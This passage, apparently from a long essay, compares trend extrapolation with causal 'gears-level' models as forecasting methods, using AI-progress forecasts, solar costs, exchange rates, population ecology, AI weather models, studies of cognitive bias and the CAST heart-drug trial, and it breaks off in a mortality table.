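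In 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results, with a parameter that equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is less than 1 if the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao reports that Hamilton found values of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord accepted this and withdrew his hypothesis, writing that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

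Zhao argues that the data can't show this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half. It completes 71 percent of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were the same on every task, it would complete 6 percent of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 25 percent, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate therefore seems to decline as tasks go on, although it is constant throughout each task.

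Repeated attempts can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant on each task and longer tasks aren't harder per minute, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task does, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. Similarly, the length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, the failure rate must therefore rise within a task, by about 50 percent each time the elapsed length doubles.

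Even this result holds only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two openly available models, and in each one, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps. So nobody yet knows whether agents fail at a rising or a falling rate as they work. Ord's half-life is still a convenient summary for tasks near the horizon, but poor evidence about tasks far beyond it.

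### Building a network without understanding it

In 2008, a few months before his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky made a claim about mechanisms that has held up much worse than his doubts about extrapolation. He argued that to design an artificial intelligence, people would have to be able to explain what intelligence is without referring to the brain. He was criticising those who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it resembled the brain. A computer chip adds, he wrote, because its maker understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, and any resemblance to an abacus is irrelevant. He compared relying on resemblance to building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping for it to "rise up and walk".

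Companies have since used large neural networks to build systems that prove famous theorems, without any agreed account of what intelligence is.

The weak assumption was that the designer has to understand how intelligence works. To train a network, an engineer needs only a way to measure its errors and work out which small changes would reduce them. Training then finds billions of weights that nobody could have written down. Evolution had already produced intelligence without a designer, so it was known to be possible in principle without that understanding. AlexNet, which learned from labelled photographs what to look for, was an early sign in 2012 that engineers could do without it too.

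Yudkowsky was right that a network's resemblance to a brain is not enough reason to expect it to be intelligent. Earthworms have neurons too, and a network with random weights does nothing useful, however much it looks like a brain. He also told a commenter at the time that he respected researchers who knew what the standard training method was and wasn't good for. But his argument against reasoning from resemblance didn't support the further claim that builders need a theory of intelligence.

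In a September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He concluded that reality can be more extreme than his confident predictions, and took this as a reason to expect AI to become dangerous sooner. He was conceding a point about speed and generality, and did not revisit the 2008 argument.

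### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a more careful claim in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He had tried to get language models to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks. He argued that the problem was that they didn't improve with practice. A human assistant learns an employer's preferences over months, while a model starts each session with the same abilities, and nobody can give it lasting feedback. He called this missing ability continual learning. In a summary quoted in *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, he blamed the models' missing abilities, rather than stodgy management, for large companies' slowness to use them.

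That December, he added a test in an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying to train models in specific skills, such as browsing the web and using Excel. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job, this training was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not imminent. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

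In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind about the date in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that models don't learn on the job as humans do, and that this makes them less productive. He notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he now argues that AI can automate AI research without humanlike learning, and that the automated research can then develop it.

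Patel's main reason was progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Progress was fastest on well-defined problems whose answers are easy to check. Critics say that mathematics also needs new questions and new theories, but Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which changes improve training. He also cites signs that AI is already speeding up this research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that work on well-defined tasks was going twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

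He considers the objection that choosing what to measure is the hard part, since a model can score well on a bad measure without getting any better. He answers that AI research already has good measures, such as the loss on unseen text, and that others are easy to think of, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. This reply is convincing for pretraining but less so for continual learning, because measuring it well might require tracking a model through months of ordinary work.

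Researchers have also tried a more direct approach, updating a model repeatedly in small steps so that it learns on the job, but after several hundred updates models start to lose general abilities. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, described this problem on Patel's podcast in September 2026, according to 张's Chinese summary in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. He and the two other guests expected companies to release new models more and more often, from every three months to every week, day and eventually hour, at which point the problem would be solved in practice.

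The 2025 argument was therefore right that the lack of continual learning is a real weakness, and probably right that it holds back office work. Its forecast of a long delay also rested on the assumptions that AI couldn't contribute much to its own development without continual learning, and that people would have to solve the problem at their usual pace. The first assumption now looks doubtful, and whether the second holds depends on how far automated research can go.

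### Erdil's case for longer timelines

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil has also changed his view considerably. The opening segment of Patel's April 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

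Erdil expects rapid progress in the near term. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doubts there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. For this to produce about ten years of progress in six months, each improvement has to speed up the next, and the process has to continue through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give that more than a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years.

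Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal speed. In the simple growth equation behind Davidson's model, if r is 1.25, the speed of progress rises with the fifth root of software efficiency, so research becomes 20 times as fast only after software has become 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as efficient. If r is 2, a 400-fold gain is enough. Nobody has measured r over a 3.2-million-fold gain in efficiency, or while AI did most of the research and the number of chips stayed the same. The acceleration inside Anthropic shows that AI can speed up research at the start of this range, and Erdil's doubts are about the rest of it.

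Kokotajlo answers that full automation of AI research is close, slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for so much data will then disappear fairly quickly. That is plausible, but he assumes the missing methods can be found with the chips available. A better test than Erdil's 2027 predictions would be whether efficiency gains keep accelerating at a company whose stock of chips grows slowly. Those predictions won't settle the matter because both men expect impressive new abilities.

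### Bottlenecks and limits

A limit applies to every possible design, regardless of budget. For example, some text records the results of coin flips, and no language model can correctly predict a fair flip more than half the time. A bottleneck is the part of the current system that holds the rest back, and engineers can improve it or design around it.

A bottleneck in a derivation is usually a number that somebody could change, such as LeCun's p. To establish a limit, he would have had to show that p can't rise above some value and that models can't correct their errors. Models also lack continual learning, but no known limit rules it out, since people can do it.

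Removing a bottleneck may bring only a modest gain before another takes its place. Suppose a research project spends 60 percent of its time on coding and analysis and 40 percent waiting for experiments to run. An AI that does the coding and analysis instantly makes the project 2.5 times as fast, and even better coding adds nothing. To go faster, the project needs more chips or a way to learn as much from fewer and smaller experiments. Expanding the chip supply requires building factories, which takes years. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far AI researchers could reduce the number and size of the experiments they need.

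## How the two methods have scored against each other

Hindcasts of trend formulas show how far a trend line usually misses, but not whether a causal model would have come closer. Finding that out requires comparing forecasts of the same quantity from both methods. Few people have done this for technologies. Solar power is one of the clearest cases.

### Solar power

Researchers who advise governments on climate policy use integrated assessment models, which simulate how the world's energy supply might change under different policies. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams with the actual change in the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The last column of the table converts the yearly rates into the 2020 cost of a system that cost $100 in 2010.

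| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $77 |
| Most optimistic projection | Under 6% | Over $54 |
| Actual | 15% | $20 |

Simple trend methods did much better. Way and colleagues report that a forecast published in 2010, which used only Wright's law, came far closer to the 2020 cost than any projection from these models or the International Energy Agency at the time.

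The losing models were only partly gears-level. Their parts constrained one another, because cheaper solar power led to more construction, which in turn made solar power cheaper. But they typically used Wright's law to predict how construction would lower the cost, and Wright's law includes nothing about silicon, wafers or efficiency. They were gears-level models of the energy system that treated the solar panel as a black box.

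The modellers also capped the growth of construction and set a floor on costs. Many of these models calculate the cheapest path assuming the future is fully known, so with Wright's law alone they would project implausibly fast construction of solar panels.

A cap on growth can produce most of the error by itself. Suppose costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. If production grows 44 percent a year, as solar energy output did on average for 30 years, it doubles every 1.9 years and costs fall 11 percent a year. If a modeller caps growth at 10 percent, each doubling takes 7.3 years and costs fall only 3 percent a year, which is close to the average projection.

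Nobody had measured what the caps and floors should be, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. So the comparison is strong evidence against adding guessed limits to a trend. It is much weaker evidence about a model like Kavlak and colleagues', which calculates a module's cost from its parts.

The comparison was also not entirely fair. The modelling teams call their results projections and don't intend them as forecasts. In Way and colleagues' hindcasts, most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell within the 95 percent range, but the hindcasts used actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. The 2010 forecast did better even without this advantage.

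### Experts against trend lines

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law. It checks forecasts from various past years against costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual costs more often than the experts' did, and the formulas' central estimates were closer, even though engineers know a great deal about how their technologies work.

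Every method was too pessimistic about almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies, social pressure and markets changed the whole energy sector. If so, the same change pushed all six results in the same direction, and they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, similarly cautioning that they had studied correlated technologies in a single period.

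This tested inside views rather than gears-level models, since the experts didn't have to write down how the parts fit together. Their knowledge may be more useful for rating how complex a technology's components are and how much customising they need. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts give these ratings and the forecaster then uses the cost slopes of past technologies with similar ratings. Sievert and colleagues tried this on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, and the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The method uses knowledge of a technology's components to choose a slope, broadly in line with McNerney and colleagues' model, and then extrapolates the trend.

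### Why a true model can lose

Economists ran a well-known contest of this kind on exchange rates. Structural models explain a currency's value by causes such as the money supply, income and interest rates in the two countries. In *Exchange rate models of the seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) compared several of these models with a random walk, which forecasts that next month's rate will equal today's. Their companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), found that the random walk did as well as any of the estimated models at horizons of one to twelve months.

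The models didn't fail because their inputs were hard to predict. As the later paper *Was It Real?* (1985) recalls, they did no better than the random walk even when Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of those inputs. Either the equations were wrong or the estimated coefficients were. (Economists have since found exceptions, including the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars, which tend to move with the prices of the commodities those countries export.)

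A correct equation can still forecast badly if its coefficients are poorly estimated. Suppose a cause x changes the outcome by βx, and a forecaster estimates β with a standard error of s. Using the estimate adds an average of s²x² to the squared error of the forecast, while leaving the cause out adds β²x², so including it helps only if s is smaller than β. If β is 0.5 and s is 0.7, including the cause adds 0.49x² and leaving it out adds 0.25x², so the forecaster does better to leave it out even though its effect is real. With four times as much data, s would fall to about 0.35, and the causal model would forecast better.

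A mechanistic model can forecast poorly even when its equations are correct. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, the ecologists Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated animal populations with known equations, added noise, and fitted the same equations to the noisy records using standard statistical methods. The fitted parameters were often far from the real ones, and the forecasts were inaccurate. A model-free method, which finds earlier stretches of the record that resemble the present and bases its forecast on what followed them, gave the best short-term forecasts.

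Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, worked out what had gone wrong in the simplest of the four population models. In that model,

N(t+1) = r × N(t) × (1 − N(t)/K),

where N is the population, K is the number the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate. Each year's result also gets a small random shock. With r at 3.7, the population is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow quickly. Without any shocks, a population that starts at 0.40 of K and another that starts at 0.41 are still close after three steps, at 0.86 and 0.84. After ten steps they are at 0.53 and 0.83.

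A long-range forecast from the true model is therefore unrelated to the actual population. Since the forecast and the population both vary with standard deviation σ, the typical error is √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ, compared with only σ for a flat line at the average population. Fitting the equation to 50 observations at once thus favored values of r that were too low, because they make the modeled population settle down. The fitting procedure then treated the remaining variation as measurement error.

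Hartig and Dormann cut the 50 observations into ten pieces of five and fitted each piece with its own starting point, so that small differences had no time to grow. The estimates of r became nearly unbiased, and short-term forecasts became better than those Perretti and colleagues had reported for their model-free methods. Hartig and Dormann tried this only on the simplest model but expected similar results for the others. The equation was the same in both tests, so which method forecast better depended on how well the researchers estimated the equation's parameters.

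Other tests in biology have had mixed results. *Using predator-prey models on the Canadian lynx series* (2012) describes a model of lynx and their prey that outperformed a standard statistical model that had more than twice as many parameters. Given the first 80 years of data, statistical models of that type predicted that lynx numbers would quickly return to their average, and missed the later rises and falls entirely. In *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, models of how the infection spreads also beat purely statistical ones. But *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 models of both kinds on simulated epidemics, and every model was sometimes the best and sometimes the worst.

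### Storms that the data left out

None of these contests tested the main argument for gears-level models, which is that they keep working under a distribution shift. Weather forecasting allows a direct test. Traditional forecasts come from models that calculate the movement of air, heat and moisture from physical laws. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather without using those laws. They are black-box models rather than trend extrapolations, but they depend on past data in the same way as trend extrapolation does.

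Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained three versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. The first had all the data. For the second, they removed every moment with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which was a quarter of the data. For the third, they removed the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested all three on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

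The two versions whose training data included strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well, although they tended to underestimate it. The version trained without strong storms failed to predict it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts had the storm weakening at first and never reaching Category 5. Yet it forecast ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones as well as the others did, so the usual accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem.

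However, when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, the model could still forecast strong storms there because it had learned from cyclones in other oceans. Its forecasts were less accurate than with full data. It learned nothing useful from storms outside the tropics, which have different causes, even though many have equally low pressure at their centres. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air. The relation between pressure and wind also differs.

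This is only indirect evidence for gears-level models, because Sun and colleagues didn't score a physics-based model on the same 20 storms. FourCastNet's forecasts also broke a basic balance between wind and pressure whether or not it was trained on strong storms, so a model can forecast well without getting the physics right if its training data include similar cases.

The results of direct comparisons are disputed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that a leading physics model forecast record heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 better than AI models did. The AI models' errors were larger when events broke records by wider margins, as one would expect if the models extrapolate badly.

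*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in it had learned to minimize squared error, which led them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90 percent chance of 30 °C and a 10 percent chance of 40 °C, such a model forecasts 31 °C. It never forecasts the heat wave, even when it has the odds right. A single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome, which is sometimes the extreme one.

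Wessel and colleagues therefore compared sets of forecasts, which show a range of outcomes and how likely each is. For record heat on land in 2022, two AI models beat the physics model at every horizon up to five days. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than anything in the physics model's set of forecasts, compared with 9 to 17 percent for one AI model and 11 to 21 percent for the other.

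These results are compatible with the cyclone test. A record in Wessel and colleagues' data is a temperature higher than any between 1979 and 2017 for that place, month and hour. A temperature that breaks the record in a cool region in April may be ordinary elsewhere, so the AI models could have learned about such temperatures from other places, as FourCastNet learned about storms from other oceans. For the cyclone test, however, Sun and colleagues had removed strong tropical storms everywhere from the training data.

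Later cyclone forecasts also suggest that missing data was the problem. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model located about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the main European physics model, but still underestimated the storms' strongest winds. In contrast, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes an AI model whose developers added a cyclone database to its training data. This model predicts storm strength better than specialised regional models.

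### Forecasts of AI progress

No comparably clean test exists for AI, but people have scored many individual forecasts. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

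Todd's record lets us score his claims about causes separately from his trend extrapolations. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation when models answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have worked so far. In the same article he gave numbers for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 if it continued. By his count, progress was on track for about three of those numbers and too slow for three or four.

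He made formal forecasts in August 2025, including these for the end of 2026.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |

The forecasts were slow partly because Todd often picked a rate halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, since he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last. Extending the new trend would have worked better. They were also slow because he treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. If a score has just doubled from 2 to 4 percent in a year, adding two points a year gives 10 percent after three more years, while doubling every year gives 32 percent.

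Knowing how AI works did not prevent the largest forecasting error. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. His forecast was worse because it relied partly on a claim about mechanism, that there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

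Progress accelerated during these 18 months, so nearly any trend line drawn earlier would have come out too low. Forecasters should have given more weight to recent data this time, but the same habit would lead them to overestimate progress if it slowed down. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

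In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that its technical claims mostly held up and its political and cultural claims mostly didn't.

Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then to act as agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant. Nardo counts all these predictions as correct. But Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political opinions, and an internet split into separate ideological zones. The propaganda was milder than he had feared, and the split didn't happen. He has said he was probably just wrong about persuasion.

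Nardo thinks some forecasters did well on capabilities "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously" (straight lines on a logarithmic scale), even when the results sounded like science fiction. These graphs cannot show how voters will react to an AI accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo thinks the future of AI increasingly depends on such questions, so the forecasters with the best records may have less of an advantage from now on. *AI 2027* fits this pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026.

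The argument is plausible, but Nardo probably gives the graphs too much credit. A graph of computation can predict the size of a training run, but not that chatbots will write notes to themselves. A forecaster has to work that out by thinking about what text predictors lack. Such causal reasoning produced some of Kokotajlo's best predictions, but also some of his worst. He predicted that propaganda would increase and work because AI makes persuasive text cheap to produce, but he didn't account for how hard it is to change someone's mind.

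Nardo's sample is also small, mainly nine claims from one story, and Kokotajlo did not attach a probability to each one. Politics may well be harder to forecast than technology by any method, in which case these failures are little evidence of which method is better.

### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar dispute about AI progress. Christiano expected it to mostly follow smooth trends, while Yudkowsky expected more surprises. In late 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on, and settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

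Yudkowsky was closer, but the result is weak evidence. He had rated the outcome twice as likely as Christiano had, so it doubles the odds that he is the better guide. Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable should now put that chance at 67 percent. Reaching 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, would take about five independent results like this one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or 1.1.

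The bet is even weaker evidence about the two methods. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and neither calculated his estimate from a model of how an AI would learn to solve olympiad problems. Christiano revised his estimate after looking at past problems and the scores needed for medals, so he wasn't simply extending a curve either.

### Where each method has won

Trend extrapolation has outperformed gears-level models when the record was long, its slope was steady, and the forecaster had only one or two numbers to estimate. Solar power is the best example. Of the four technologies Way and colleagues studied, the method was least accurate for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, because their record was short and erratic. But a long record helps only while the causes of the trend stay the same. In AI, forecasters who relied on the years before 2024 misjudged the years after.

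Gears-level models have forecast better than trend extrapolation when people could measure or estimate their parameters well. A forecaster can check this before trusting a model's output by asking where each number came from. The growth caps in the energy models were guesses, and the exchange-rate coefficients were estimated from the same short, noisy records that the models were meant to explain. When parameters are this poorly known, a model with fewer causes will often forecast better, even if it leaves out something real.

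The case for a gears-level model gets stronger as a forecast moves further from past conditions, but the cyclone test suggests measuring that distance by how much the causes differ. A strong storm in a different ocean was close to FourCastNet's data, while an Arctic storm with the same pressure would have helped it little with tropical storms. By this measure, an AI that completes longer software tasks may still be fairly close to past conditions, but an economy in which AI does most AI research is far from them. Nobody has measured the most important parameters for such an economy either, such as how quickly research gets harder. None of the contests above shows that either method works well when a forecast is far from past conditions and its most important parameters are unmeasured.

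## How gears-level reasoning misleads without tests

A forecaster who predicts conditions that nobody has seen yet can't check her forecast against results for years. In the meantime she has to rely on her own sense that her model is right, and psychologists have found several ways this sense misleads people.

### Overrating one's own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own knowledge of everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

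1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. For four of the items, they wrote out the mechanism step by step.
4. They answered a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

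People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). The effect has held up well. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

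One likely cause is that people confuse being able to use a device with knowing how its parts interact. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up, including answers they could get from an AI. So a person who uses language models every day can easily believe she has a gears-level model of them.

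Part of the fall in ratings may be a general loss of confidence, though. Psychologists had assumed that explaining a zipper shows people the gaps in what they know about zippers. But Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after trying to explain a zipper, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Writing out a mechanism is still an easy way for a forecaster to become more careful, but she can't tell from her loss of confidence which of her models has the gaps.

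*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) discusses the view that scientists' understanding may not be so different from everyone else's, and argues that science works because of how scientists learn to use what they do understand. A forecast of AI progress can depend on chip factories, algorithms and economics, and few people, if any, know all three well. Its author would do well to ask someone who works on each part to explain it.

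### Stories that sound likelier than their parts

At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts to estimate the probabilities of events in the following year. One group judged an event alone, and another judged the same event together with a possible cause. The table gives each group's average (geometric mean) estimates, published in 1983.

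| Event in 1983 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% |
| The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.22% |
| Oil prices rise dramatically, and American oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.36% |

The estimates that included a cause and those that didn't can't both be right. A break in relations must be at least as likely as a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations together, because the combination includes the break. Judging a combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

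Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland probably made people consider a cause they had overlooked or given too little weight. That is useful, but an analyst who thinks of a new cause should also raise the estimate for the simple event, to at least the estimate for the detailed one.

This mistake is easy to make with forecasts from causal models because they are detailed stories. Suppose a forecast has five steps, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones happen. The whole story then has a 33 percent chance of coming true (0.8⁵). But a technology can often arrive by more than one route. With three independent routes, each 33 percent likely to work, the chance that at least one works is 70 percent. A forecaster who has thought of only one route can therefore be too confident in her story and still underestimate the chance that the technology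 arrives.

### Plans that leave out the obstacles

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported asking 37 university students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 34 days, and the average thesis took 55. Even when the students assumed everything would go as badly as it could, their average estimate was only 49 days.

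Thinking through the details of a task can make people more overoptimistic about when they will finish it. In a later study, one group described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A group that gave no details expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. People's plans list the steps they intend to take, but seldom include delays such as illness or a broken printer. In another study, students expected to finish an assignment ten days early but finished it one day early, as they said they usually did.

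Hanson's warning about bias drew on this kind of evidence, but it applies less directly to forecasting other people's technology. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish, the observers tended to overestimate the delay. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to distrust a company's own launch dates, but a weaker reason to expect an outsider's causal model to give too early a date. In Bio Anchors, for example, the error about algorithmic progress made the forecast date too late.

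### The weighted wheel

People can also improve a machine without understanding it. A 2019 experiment in Lille, France, tested this with a four-spoked wheel that rolled one metre down a pair of sloping rails. Each spoke carried a weight with 12 possible positions, which allows 20,736 (12⁴) arrangements. Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle (a low moment of inertia), and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. These aims conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

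Maxime Derex and colleagues put 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the speeds they produced. Afterwards, each student guessed which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The final wheels of the first students in each chain averaged about 124 metres an hour, or one metre every 29 seconds. Those of the fifth students reached 146, and the best possible speed was about 154. But the students' scores on the ten questions went from 4.6 to 4.5. Speed had risen by about 70 percent of the possible improvement, with no measurable gain in understanding.

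In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next one. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that mentioned both inertia and the centre of mass. Fifteen got one about inertia only, 17 got one about the centre of mass only, and 18 got something irrelevant.

The incomplete theories narrowed what people tried. Students who had read about inertia mostly built balanced wheels with the weights near the axle. They then did better on questions about inertia and worse on questions about the centre of mass, because a person who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same pattern. A forecaster with an incomplete model could make the same mistake by collecting data only on the causes the model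 includes.

Later researchers have disputed the claim about understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a French team including the psychologist François Osiurak rebuilt the wheel, used a longer test of 24 questions, and reported that understanding did improve as the wheels got faster. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the original ten questions were unrelated to wheel speed, but the written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. They argue that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare pictures of wheels, when they had practiced building them. Their evidence is somewhat weak because they kept comparing their results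 with the earlier ones while recruiting, and stopped when adding people no longer made a difference.

So the Lille students may have learned more than their scores suggest. Still, people can clearly get close to the best design with a poor theory, and passing theories on didn't speed the students up. This counts against arguments that engineers can't build something until they understand it, such as Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about artificial intelligence.

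The Lille and Gothenburg experiments don't show that gears-level models are useless. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth points out that with different weights or a steeper ramp, people might have to restart their search, while the equations for the wheel would stay essentially the same. He predicts that people would be more likely to learn the principles if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels and ramps. The experiments didn't test this because they used one wheel and one slope throughout.

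### The heart drugs that raised mortality

Medical researchers have tested far more causal arguments than technology forecasters have, and one of the best-known failures of such an argument came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced many extra beats. These deaths often result from ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping, and an extra beat at a bad moment can trigger it. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats very well, so doctors expected them to save lives and were already prescribing them.

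The trial enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first tried drugs on each patient until one suppressed at least 80 percent of the extra beats. Only patients for whom this worked entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. The final figures appeared in 1991.

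| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

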